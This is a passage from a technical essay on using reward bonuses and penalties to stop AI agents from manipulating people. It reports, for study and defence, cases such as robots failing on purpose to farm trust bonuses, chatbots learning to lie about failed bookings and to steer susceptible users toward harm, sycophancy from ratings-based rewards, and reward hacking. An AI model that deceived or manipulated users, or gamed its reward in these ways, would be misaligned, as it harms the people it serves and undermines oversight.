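This advantage is a problem for the lying robot. Advice to be honest counts as bad advice under PIES because it steers the robot away from the policy with the highest task reward. PIES would therefore let the robot return to lying, and a larger C would only delay this.

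An exploration bonus rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, so it fades as those states become familiar rather than on a fixed timetable. The agent can measure familiarity by counting visits or by checking how well it predicts what it observes. If the bonus is divided by the square root of the number of visits, for example, it falls to a tenth of its original size after 100 visits. Bahrpeyma also describes Bayesian methods, in which a designer's prior beliefs about the reward count for less as the agent gathers evidence.

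Such bonuses can last longer in the parts of a task that the agent knows less well, which a single schedule does not allow. But familiarity is a poor reason to relax a penalty on manipulation. A robot that has often misled distrustful people has good evidence of how well misleading them works, so it needs the penalty more than a robot that has never tried.

Many learners store past experiences with their rewards and train on them repeatedly. As Bahrpeyma notes, a stored reward reflects the bonus at the time of collection, so old bonuses can keep influencing the learner after the weight has reached zero. If the designer stores the task reward and the bonus separately, the learner can recalculate their sum with the current weight.

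### Does the behaviour return when the penalty stops?

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have removed a manipulation penalty midway through training and compared the result with an otherwise identical run that kept it. The nearest example is *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), whose method removes penalties once the unwanted behaviours have disappeared.

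*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a suppressed behaviour returns during later training, although it did not use a fading penalty. The researchers first trained language models to follow planted hints to wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. When a hint was present, the larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, switched to the planted answer on 70.3% of the questions it answered correctly without a hint.

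Several methods reduced this rate sharply. Fine-tuning on correct reasoning reduced it to 5.9%, and reinforcement learning that rewarded the true answer and penalized the planted one reduced it to 6.6%. He and colleagues also developed PEARL, which adds an exercise to reinforcement learning in which the model continues from partway through an answer that is already going wrong and is rewarded for recovering. PEARL reduced the rate to 2.0%.

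They then trained the models further, either on the data that had produced the bad behaviour or on unrelated reasoning problems. Ordinary fine-tuning often looked successful at first but left the behaviour easy to reactivate. In most settings, the behaviour returned least often with PEARL. One exception was Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, where ordinary fine-tuning on the hint questions held up better against large amounts of the original bad data.

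A low rate of misbehaviour when a penalty ends is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour will not return. The comparison with the lying robot is loose, because the later training used either examples of the misbehaviour or unrelated material. After the robot's penalty fades, its task reward still favours lying, so it could start lying again without being shown any examples.

PEARL suggests that, before reducing a penalty, a designer could start some training missions with a person whose trust is already low. The robot would then practise giving honest advice in the situation where lying benefits it most. This might help a learner that generalises from experience, but it would not help the reconnaissance robot, which calculates its best policy for every level of trust.

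### Tuning the weight by task reward

Instead of setting a schedule, a designer can let a second optimisation process choose the weight. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, trained agents on the reward

r + zf,

where r is the task reward, f is a bonus supplied by the designer, and z is a weight that can differ between situations. An inner process trains the agent on this sum. An outer process adjusts z so that the resulting agent earns as much of r as possible.

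The outer process has to estimate how a change in z would change the agent's policy. Hu and colleagues tried three approximations, one of which covers a single learning step. Raising z makes the actions that the bonus favours slightly more likely after that step. If those actions lead to more task reward than the alternatives, the outer process raises z. Otherwise, it lowers z.

In a pole-balancing test, the bonus rewarded pushes that straightened the pole, and its average weight rose from 1.0 to 1.5 with one method and to 1.8 with another. When a penalty for straightening the pole replaced the bonus, the weights became negative, which turned the harmful penalty into a helpful reward.

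That is impressive for speeding up learning but alarming for preventing manipulation. If honesty reduces task reward, the outer process will lower the weight on the honesty bonus, and a negative weight would reward the robot for lying.

Hu and colleagues saw something similar happen to a safety rule. In five simulated movement tasks, they used a bonus for keeping the average torque at a robot's joints below 0.25. The limit came from research that had used it as a safety constraint, but they judged their own agents only by task reward. In two tasks, Hopper and Walker2d, their methods increased the torque. In Hopper, two of the methods first reduced it and then raised it again, which Hu and colleagues attribute to low torque being bad for the task.

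The two-level method of Gupta and colleagues adjusts the weights on the task reward and the bonus, along with a learned extra reward and the discount factor used in training. It estimates how a change would affect the policy after the inner training has settled, instead of after one step. In a pole-balancing task with a maximum score of 500, they tested a bonus for imitating a bad policy. Simply adding this bonus to the task reward gave a score of about 9, while their method reached 475.5. With a bonus for imitating a good policy, simple addition did slightly better, at 498.9 compared with 487.2.

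Gupta and colleagues recognised that always ignoring the bonus can be one of the best solutions for the outer process. To avoid this solution, which they call trivial, they added a preference for rewards that let the agent learn well with a low discount factor. This preference favours bonuses that give quick and useful feedback about the task, so it does not favour a bonus that makes the agent honest at the task's expense.

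Tuning the weight of such a bonus for task reward alone would set it to zero. At zero, the agent already follows the best policy for the task, so no other weight can increase its task reward.

In the two-round example, the outer process would choose a weight below 0.014, which is too small to change the robot's advice. In the 2021 simulations with a good scanner, the bonus lowered the score by 65 points per mission when a distrustful person did the opposite of what the robot advised, so the outer process would remove it.

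The argument assumes that the agent optimises correctly, which requires a correct model of the person. When the distrustful person ignored the robot instead, the bonus added 46 points by making up for the robot's mistake about them. An outer process that learned from real missions would then keep the bonus. If the robot met both kinds of people, the bonus would raise the average score as long as more than about 59% of them ignored advice they distrusted.

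Tuning by task reward therefore preserves honesty only where honesty helps the mission. A designer could include honesty in what the outer process maximises, but would then have to decide how many points of task reward it is worth, which is the same decision as choosing the weight by hand.

### Choosing a limit instead of a weight

It may be easier to decide how much manipulation to tolerate than how many points it should cost. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets a limit and the training process finds the weight. Let M be how often the agent manipulates and d the limit. After each round of training, the weight of the penalty is updated by the rule

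λ ← max(0, λ + η(M − d)),

where η is a small step size. The weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below. (The 2023 trust bonus does the reverse, limiting the loss on the task and leaving the amount of lying open.)

The rule moves the weight in the right direction because a higher weight never leads to more manipulation, as long as the agent finds its best policy each time. Suppose one policy is best at a weight of λ₁ and another is best at a higher weight of λ₂. They earn task rewards of R₁ and R₂ and manipulate at rates of M₁ and M₂. Since each policy is best at its own weight,

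R₁ − λ₁M₁ ≥ R₂ − λ₁M₂ and R₂ − λ₂M₂ ≥ R₁ − λ₂M₁.

Adding these inequalities and rearranging gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(M₁ − M₂) ≥ 0, so M₂ cannot be larger than M₁.

For the advising robot, M could be the share of recommendations that contradict its own scan, which a designer can count directly. In the two-round example, suppose the designer penalises lies only in round one, with a limit of 10% and a step size of 0.01. At first the robot lies every time, so the weight rises by 0.009 per update and passes the break-even value of 0.014 on the second update. The robot then becomes honest, and the weight falls by 0.001 per update until lying again yields more reward than honesty.

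Averaged over many updates, the robot lies about 10% of the time, and the weight stays close to 0.014 though no one calculated that value. But each individual policy lies either always or never in round one, so if the designer stops training at the wrong moment, the finished robot will lie to everyone.

A limit of zero avoids this problem in the example, because the weight rises to 0.02 and stays there. But real learners occasionally try bad actions by chance. With a limit of zero, each bad action would raise the weight and nothing would lower it, so the penalty could eventually overwhelm the task, as the stacked penalties in *RLNVR* did.

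Hu and colleagues used reward constrained policy optimisation, an algorithm for constrained problems, as one of the baselines in their torque experiments. Their own methods did far better than the baselines in Hopper. But they measured success by task reward, and an algorithm that respects a torque limit is likely to lose some of that reward.

A multiplier falls only while the agent stays within the limit, and it rises again if the manipulation returns. The PIES weight and the 2021 trust bonus shrink on a schedule, whether or not the agent still has a reason to manipulate. The multiplier's advantage lasts only while someone keeps measuring the manipulation and updating the weight. When training ends, the designer of a robot that plans each mission from scratch has to leave the final weight in its reward, because a planner that maximises the task reward alone will find the same lies again.

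## How can the bonus distort the objective it was meant to protect?

A designer might accept a bonus that loses the team some points if it makes the robot lie less. But an agent maximises the bonus as written, and it can sometimes collect the bonus without becoming more honest or useful.

### Riding in circles

In the best-known example, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated rider to balance a bicycle and then reach a goal, as described in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their first experiments rewarded the rider for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The rider went round in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near the starting point, because on each lap it collected the bonus while heading towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

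A lecture on the paper by Ng and colleagues uses a row of positions leading to a goal worth 100 points to illustrate the problem. Each step costs the agent 1 point, and the designer adds 3 points for a step forward. A step forward then earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the agent gains 1 point by going forward and back again. With no discounting and no time limit, it can earn more by doing this forever than by reaching the goal. If the designer also takes away 3 points for a step back, the same pair of steps is worth −2, as it was before the bonus, and the agent heads for the goal.

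Potential-based bonuses guarantee this cancellation. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to bonuses that don't cancel. A designer should still test a bonus that is supposed to cancel. The flawed method that Behboudian and colleagues examined had passed its original tests because those tests used only good advice, which hid that it could lead an agent to a worse policy.

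### Breaking trust in order to repair it

A trust bonus can create the same kind of loop. Suppose the designer rewards the robot in proportion to every rise in trust and charges nothing when trust falls. The person has had many good experiences with the robot, so α is 500 and β is 50, which makes trust 0.909. As in the reconnaissance mission, a correct recommendation adds 10 to α and a wrong one adds 20 to β. The table compares two ways of giving 51 recommendations:

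| | 51 correct | One deliberate failure, then 50 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Trust after the first recommendation | 0.911 | 0.877 |
| Trust at the end | 0.953 | 0.935 |
| Total of all rises in trust | 0.044 | 0.057 |
| Total of all falls in trust | 0 | 0.032 |
| Rises minus falls | 0.044 | 0.025 |

The robot that fails on purpose earns a bonus about 31% larger, although the person ends up trusting it less. The failure lowers trust, so trust has more room to rise again.

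The robot can benefit from this even in a short mission. From the same starting point, one failure followed by four correct recommendations earns a larger bonus than five correct ones. Discounting reduces the advantage, but with a discount factor of 0.9, the failure still increases the total bonus over 51 rounds by about 18%.

The result also doesn't depend much on how heavily people count failures. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which failures lowered trust about 1.5 times as much as successes raised it. If a wrong recommendation adds 15 to β instead of 20, the robot that fails once still collects 0.054. Data from people in the table-clearing task in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* are also consistent with the result. A success raised their trust more when trust was low, which is why a robot can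 gain by lowering trust first.

Whether a robot would do this depends on how much the failure hurts the task. Suppose the designer sets the weight so that the honest robot's gain of 0.044 is worth 30 points. The deliberate failure then earns about 9 extra points, so the robot will fail on purpose whenever failing loses the team fewer points than that.

The obvious remedy is to penalize losses of trust. If the penalty equals the full loss, the bonuses and penalties add up to the overall change in trust, and the honest robot earns 0.044 compared with 0.025. A partial penalty can be too small. In this example, the robot still gains from the failure unless the penalty is at least 43% of the lost trust. Guo and colleagues included a penalty for falling trust in the general version of their 2023 design.

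Their 2021 bonus doesn't penalize losses of trust, but it avoids this loop because it gives the same reward for every gain in trust, however small. A robot that fails once misses one reward and gets nothing extra for restoring the lost trust.

### When trust is already too high

Penalizing the robot for losing trust stops it from breaking trust just to repair it, but the bonus still rewards any increase in trust. That is a mistake if the person already trusts the robot to do something it does badly.

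The table-clearing study tested both situations. Each object had its own scores:

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Can of fish | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

In the experiments with people, the robot always succeeded, so building trust was useful. People stepped in to save the glass 31% less often online and 71% less often in the laboratory when the robot planned with a model of trust than when it ignored trust.

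The researchers then simulated a robot that failed with the glass 90% of the time. Letting it try was worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points on average, so the person should have stepped in. They lowered the reward for a bottle to 0.3 and allowed the robot to fail on purpose with any object.

The robot that maximised the team's score began with the can to find out how much the person trusted it. If the person let it continue, it inferred that their trust was high, deliberately failed with the bottles, and left the glass until last, when the person was likely to step in. A second robot, which maximised trust instead, began with the glass. Trust was lowest at the start, so the person was more likely to step in and never see it fail. If it did fail, failing early would also reduce trust less than failing later.

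Over 10,000 simulated runs, the robot that maximised the team's score averaged −1.36 points and the one that maximised trust averaged −1.65. The second robot had no task reward, so it represents the extreme case of a heavily weighted trust bonus. These results came from simulations based on a model fitted to people's choices, although Guo and colleagues described them as a finding from a study with people.

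The robot with the better score also manipulated the person by staging failures to change their trust. Few people would endorse that method, even if they were glad to save the glass. The robot arm in the study could not speak, so it had few other ways to communicate its weakness. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends reducing excessive trust more honestly, by revealing the conditions under which a robot may fail.

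A bonus for gaining trust is supposed to make a robot honest, but it can also give the robot a reason to hide its limits. If the robot warns someone that it usually drops glasses, it will probably lose some of that person's trust, and with it some of the bonus.

### Aiming for the right amount of trust

Researchers call trust *calibrated* when it matches what a system can do. Guo and colleagues' target-based bonus is meant to calibrate trust. The bonus is positive if the person's trust moves closer to a target t* or stays equally close, and negative if it moves further away.

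When trust is above the target, the bonus rewards the robot for giving wrong advice. Suppose the target is 0.8 and the person's trust is 0.909, as in the earlier example. A correct recommendation raises trust to 0.911, while a wrong one lowers it to 0.877, which is closer to the target. This resembles the case of the robot that failed with the bottles on purpose.

The best target depends on how much trust honest behaviour would produce. In the reconnaissance mission, trust in an honest robot would eventually settle at about 0.60, below its accuracy of about 75%, because each failure counts twice as much as a success. If the designer sets the target below 0.60, the robot will sometimes gain by making deliberate mistakes. If the designer sets it at 0.75 to match the accuracy, trust will usually stay below the target, and the bonus will work like an ordinary reward for gaining trust.

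A bonus can also cause problems when its target changes over time. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a test system that subtracts an estimate of a machine's trustworthiness from an estimate of a person's trust in it. If the difference exceeds a threshold in either direction, the system displays a warning and changes the instructions to its language model. It uses the difference to help the person, not as a reward.

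If a designer penalised the gap between trust and trustworthiness, a robot could reduce the penalty by becoming less trustworthy. If the designer measured trustworthiness by the share of correct recommendations, the 2021 results for a distrustful reverse-psychology person would give a gap of about 0.05 for the lying robot (0.27 against a final trust of 0.22) and 0.25 for the honest one (0.73 against 0.48), so the penalty would favour the lying robot. The designer could avoid this by basing the target on something the robot's advice cannot change, such as the accuracy of its scanner.

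Even a well-chosen target for trust doesn't specify when the person should rely on the robot. Someone clearing the table should let it carry the bottles but stop it from carrying the glass, and no single level of trust describes both decisions. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) defines perfect calibration as knowing when the AI is right and when it is wrong. It measures the distance from this ideal as the reward a team loses by trusting or distrusting the AI at the wrong times. This is a better measure for a bonus because it counts trust only where it affects the task. But the designer has to know which decision would have been best, and in many tasks the designer never finds out.

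*Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) suggests changing the robot's model of the task. In the paper's setting, a supervisor watches the robot less as their trust grows. According to the paper, complete trust is acceptable if an unwatched robot cannot cause a catastrophe. Otherwise, the designer could add to the model a small probability that the robot fails while unobserved, with a large penalty and a sharp loss of trust if it does. For example, if the penalty is 5 points for watching the robot and 1,000 for an uncaught failure, the supervisor should keep watching whenever the chance of such a failure is above 0.5%. With this change, the robot has a reason within the task not to encourage complete trust, although that reason is only as good as the designer's estimate of the risk.

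### Collecting the bonus without the benefit

All these designs must measure trust, which is not directly visible. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) reports that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often people follow an AI's predictions. If a designer used this count as the bonus, a robot could raise the count by recommending whatever people were already inclined to do.

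Suppose the intelligence report gives a building a 70% chance of containing a threat, but the robot's more accurate scan says 6%. The person's trust in the robot is 0.6, and when they ignore its advice they rely on the report. If the robot honestly advises them to leave the gear off, they do so 72% of the time. If it repeats the mistaken report and recommends the gear, they wear it 88% of the time.

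At this site, the false advice lowers the team's score by about 23 points on average, so the robot would give it only if each accepted recommendation earned more than about 144 points. But if the better choice about the gear were worth only 5 points more than the worse one, 19 points per accepted recommendation would be enough. So the robot would tend to agree with people in close decisions, where a second opinion could easily change their minds.

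Hidden lies like those of the card-game robot are another shortcut. A designer could make them riskier by turning over the cards in a random sample of rounds.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses *reward hacking* to mean that a reward lets a policy exploit an unintended shortcut. Adding a detector may not close the shortcut, because penalising what the detector flags can teach a model to evade it. If an agent can choose any policy, including random mixtures of policies, the only useful measure that is completely safe to maximise is one that ranks every policy in the same order as the real goal, and few measures of trust or honesty come close to doing so. A separate measure that the agent is not rewarded for therefore helps, such as an audit of whether the robot's advice matched its scan.

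### How a new reward weakened a safeguard

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

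OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that its combined changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

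This can happen without any change to the primary signal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 points below a candid one, while users' ratings score it 0.5 points higher. If the ratings have a weight of 0.5, they add only 0.25 points for flattery, so the model gets more reward for candor. Raising the weight to 0.7 increases that gain to 0.35 points, which is enough to make flattery the better-rewarded answer.

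In this case, adding people's ratings as a bonus encouraged a form of manipulation that an existing reward had been limiting. A designer who wanted a language model to earn people's trust might well choose that bonus.

The episode is good evidence that this can happen in a widely used product, but weaker evidence about how much the ratings contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and the company suspected that combining them had caused the problem. A designer who tests a new bonus separately could miss a similar problem.

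OpenAI's standard evaluations of the model looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The company relied on the positive results and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision. The user test was especially poor at catching the problem because it measured users' approval, which was also part of the new reward.

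Afterwards, OpenAI said that it would add tests for sycophancy and block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the evidence was qualitative and the other measures looked good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That extra weight should help if people come to regret having been flattered, but it would help less if they go on enjoying it, so the separate tests for sycophancy are probably the more reliable safeguard.

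### Making the task last longer

A bonus paid at every step can also give an agent a reason to delay finishing. Suppose finishing a task earns 1 point and the discount factor is 0.99. Waiting one step and then finishing earns the bonus for that step plus 0.99 points, so any bonus above 0.01 points makes waiting worth more than finishing now. The same calculation applies at each later step, so the agent keeps waiting until it runs out of time.

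Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) warned about this problem in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, a study of bonuses written by language models. The models wrote short programs that rewarded simulated agents in small grid worlds for progress such as finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. One of the two most common faults was "reward flooding", in which the agent keeps collecting bonuses for intermediate progress.

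A bad bonus could be worse than none. In a world where agents had to get past lava, they succeeded 64.4% of the time without a bonus and 38.2% with the language model's first attempt at one, although results varied widely between training runs. In a small world with a key and a door, success fell from 99.8% to 85.3%. Better bonuses helped greatly in harder worlds. In a larger version of the key-and-door task, success rose from 2.3% without a bonus to 97.6% with the language model's revised one.

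Wang and colleagues suggest giving a bonus only once for each milestone, such as picking up the key, so the agent can't collect it repeatedly by waiting or by dropping the key and picking it up again. The agent may still take a detour to reach a milestone it doesn't need, so a one-time bonus can also change the best policy.

Wang and colleagues also ran a short training test after each attempt at a bonus, looking for agents that earned a lot of reward without completing the task. If the average reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%, their program sent a warning to the language model, which then revised the bonus. The check sometimes gave false alarms, and it did not suit running and hopping tasks, which have no clear point of success. Much of the improvement also seems to have come from describing common faults to the language model in advance. When the researchers gave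 the first attempts the same guidance as the revisions, revising showed no clear benefit in any of the six comparisons after correction for multiple tests.

The reconnaissance robot cannot prolong its mission, because the number of sites is fixed, but suppose it could add buildings. Searching a building that is certainly empty loses the team about 10 points if the person's trust is 0.9, because they occasionally put the gear on anyway. A constant bonus of 20 points for correct advice would turn that loss into a gain of about 10 points for the robot, so it would keep searching empty buildings. The 2021 bonus would not have this effect at the end of a mission, because it has almost disappeared by then. The same decay also lets the robot return to lying.

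The 2023 bonus has the opposite problem. At each site, it equals c(γα′ − α), where α′ is the new value of α and c is about 9.7 points for a 15-site mission with an ε of 300. If α is 200, even a correct recommendation that raises it to 210 changes the robot's reward by 9.7 × (0.9 × 210 − 200), or about −107 points. This does no harm in a mission of fixed length, because the robot would lose even more by giving wrong advice. But a robot that could stop early would avoid the deduction by doing so. Every site already has a negative score, so such a robot would need a reward for finishing the mission, and the trust bonus would counteract that reward. Grześ's remedy of a zero final potential would remove the reason to stop early, but it would also remove the bonus's effect on lying.

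## Do such terms work in recommender systems and language models?

Guo and colleagues could give their simulated person a trust score and a rule for how it changed. But a designer trying to keep a recommender system or language model from manipulating people has to estimate what they want or believe, usually with another model. Nearly all tests of such terms have used simulated people. The terms usually reduced whatever they measured, while their effect on the main task ranged from a loss of about 30% to a modest gain.

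### Penalising changes in what people want

A recommender that plans ahead may get more engagement by steering people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed penalising changes in taste that depart from "safe shifts", which are changes the designer is willing to trust.

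They used two baselines. One is the person's initial preferences, so any change counts as a departure. The other is how those preferences would have developed under a recommender that picks items at random, which is a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

Write uₜ for the person's preferences at step t and xₜ for the item they choose. Both are lists of numbers, and their product uₜ·xₜ measures how engaging the person finds the item. If ûₜ stands for the preferences the person would have had under a safe shift, the departure from it is

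D = Σ E[uₜ·xₜ − ûₜ·xₜ].

This scores the same items twice, once by the person's actual preferences and once by the preferences they would otherwise have had. The gap is large if the person now enjoys items that would have left them cold. The recommender is then trained to maximise

E[uₜ·xₜ + ν₁(u₀·xₜ) + ν₂(ũₜ·xₜ)],

where u₀ is the person's initial preferences, ũₜ is their preferences under the random recommender, and ν₁ and ν₂ are weights. Carroll and colleagues gave all three terms equal weight. Apart from an overall factor of three, this is the same as taking the engagement and subtracting a third of each of the two departures.

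They tested the idea on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle. The users gradually adopted preferences that they expected the recommender to satisfy. They all started in roughly the same place, but their choices were most predictable around two other directions, so a recommender could gain by moving them there. The table gives the total value of the chosen items, averaged over 1,000 simulated histories:

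| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under the random recommender | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement, but it changed people's preferences so much that the items it recommended were worth nothing by the preferences people started with. Making the recommender short-sighted, one way to remove the incentive to change preferences, reduced the shift but didn't stop it.

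The penalty kept people's preferences closer to both baselines. It also lowered the planner's engagement by 30%, to below that of the short-sighted recommender. Carroll and colleagues describe this drop as a slight expense. The sum rose from 6.33 to 16.05, but some increase was to be expected because the penalised recommender was maximising that sum.

A real recommender cannot observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues trained a second model to infer them from the simulated users' past choices, and used it in place of the users. A penalised recommender trained this way still reached a sum of 15.52. But the model overestimated the unpenalised recommender's sum as 7.17, when it was actually 3.36. It ranked the two recommenders correctly but understated the harm done by the unpenalised one.

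Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that no list of safe shifts will be complete, so their method will also penalise harmless recommenders. For example, suppose a service introduces someone to jazz and they come to love it. If they would never have found jazz by browsing at random, the service is penalised for a change they are glad of.

The simulation was deliberately built so that planning ahead would lead to manipulation. The results therefore show that a penalty can work when this problem exists, but not how often it occurs on real platforms.

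### What chatbots learn from users' approval

The reconnaissance robot has no incentive to change a person's trust when only one round is left, but a chatbot trained on its users' ratings can have an incentive to manipulate them even in a single reply, because its reward depends on how they rate that reply.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training. They trained it further with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from replies labelled good or bad. Other language models played the users and rated the model's replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

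In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence in users who wanted encouragement. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

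Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, meaning that these users would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise them from background information in the conversation and to mislead them while treating everyone else properly. It scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so an average test score is weak evidence about manipulation that affects so few users.

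The researchers tried two kinds of remedy. One of these, mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

The other remedy used a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge each conversation and remove harmful ones from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot switched to a form of manipulation that is harder for a judge or a user to identify. It stopped lying about bookings and learned to steer people away from making them, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

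Williams and colleagues also tried using the flagged replies as examples of what to avoid, the closest to a penalty of all their methods. No version of the filter was clearly the best. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot still learned to behave badly from borderline replies that the judge had not flagged.

All of this work used simulated users, who sometimes rewarded the chatbot in unrealistic ways. Williams and colleagues argue that the result matters if even a small minority of people give such feedback. The GPT-4o episode suggests that ratings from real users can push a model in a similar direction.

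### Penalising false beliefs

A designer who knows the relevant facts can penalise the chatbot for leaving the listener with false beliefs, instead of asking a judge whether each reply looks harmful. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) developed a measure of such false beliefs, called *belief misalignment*, in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*.

In their main task, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. There are five facts about the house, such as whether it has a garage and whether the neighbourhood is quiet. Write φ for the list of true answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and b for the buyer's beliefs in the same form. If the seller sends n messages, belief misalignment is

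(1/n)(‖φ − b_end‖ − ‖φ − b_start‖),

where ‖φ − b‖ is the number of facts that the buyer has wrong. A positive score means that the buyer ended up further from the truth. In one of the paper's examples, a buyer starts with two false beliefs and has none after three messages, for a score of −2/3.

Belief misalignment can detect deception that contains no false statement, such as vague praise that leads a customer to assume a laptop has a touchscreen. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 20 people to rate how deceptive 60 conversations were. Its correlation with their ratings was 0.79, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for four other measures.

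Apart from the division by n, a penalty on this measure is an undiscounted potential-based bonus whose potential is minus the number of false beliefs. A seller therefore gains nothing by planting a false belief and then correcting it, but the penalty depends on the buyer's final beliefs, so it can still change the best policy.

Dividing by n means that a deceptive seller could reduce the penalty by talking for longer. Planting two false beliefs in four messages gives a score of 0.5, while planting them in eight messages gives 0.25.

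The formula also does not count false beliefs the listener already had. In another of the paper's examples, a charity worker avoids mentioning that the charity has not yet helped 100 children. The donor believed from the start that it had, so the omission adds nothing to the score. The reported score of 0.25 comes from two other beliefs that changed. One of these concerned a planned community kitchen, which the worker described correctly and at length, so the apparent change may be an error by the language model that estimated the donor's beliefs.

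Abdulhai and colleagues measured deception in four tasks: selling a house, giving nutrition advice, raising money for a charity and bargaining over a set of items. They trained models to reduce deception only in the house task, using about 9,700 pieces of dialogue for training and another 2,400 for testing.

They describe the training reward as a combination of task success and a penalty for deception, but they give neither a formula for combining the two nor a weight. Their best result came from a model trained to minimise belief misalignment alone, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The last column shows how much lower that model's misalignment was than each alternative's:

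| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment | Reduction achieved by PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before instruction training | 0.52 | 0.42 | 74% |
| Llama 8B, after instruction training | 0.53 | 0.49 | 78% |
| Llama 70B, told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.75 | 85% |
| Gemma 27B, told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.33 | 67% |
| Fine-tuned on dialogues | 0.52 | 0.37 | 70% |
| Fine-tuned on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 | 56% |
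| KTO, task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 | 75% |
| KTO, deception only | 0.39 | 0.28 | 61% |
| KTO, task reward and deception | 0.41 | 0.29 | 62% |
| REINFORCE, deception only | 0.41 | 0.20 | 45% |
| PPO, deception only | 0.40 | 0.11 | – |

Abdulhai and colleagues say that PPO reduced deception without a significant sacrifice in performance. But task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 for the instruction-trained Llama model to 0.40 with PPO. The penalty may not have caused this drop, because the model trained with KTO on task reward alone also scored only 0.40.

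The fairest test of an added term compares the KTO model trained on task reward with the one trained on both task reward and deception. Misalignment fell from 0.44 to 0.29, and task reward hardly changed. This is encouraging, but KTO had not made the seller any better at its task than an untrained model. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of how much task reward a seller that had become good at persuading people would lose by being honest. A designer who cares about both measures might prefer simple fine-tuning on filtered dialogues, which kept task reward at 0.52 and reduced misalignment to 0.25.

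The 77.6% reduction also depends on where the scale starts. Scores in the house task generally ranged from −1 to 0.5 before the researchers rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. If the rescaling was linear over that range, a seller who left the buyer's beliefs unchanged would score 0.67. In that case, the instruction-trained model's 0.49 means that its buyers already ended up somewhat closer to the truth on average than they started, and PPO's 0.11 means that they ended up much closer. PPO made the seller more informative, but it did not necessarily remove 77.6% of the deception.

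Telling a model to be truthful did not work reliably. In the house task, the instruction raised the larger Llama model's misalignment from 0.68 to 0.75. Adding a penalty during training can therefore do more than a prompt alone, at least in tasks where a designer can list the relevant facts in advance. The penalty would not cover a seller who flatters or pressures the buyer without changing any of the five beliefs.

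### Penalties written during training

In tasks such as counselling, nobody can list every relevant fact or every bad habit in advance. Dynalize, the method in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, has a language model write new penalties during training.

The main reward comes from a *reward model*, which predicts which of two replies people would prefer. Training on it for long enough tends to produce replies that score well without being better. Dynalize changes the reward for a reply to

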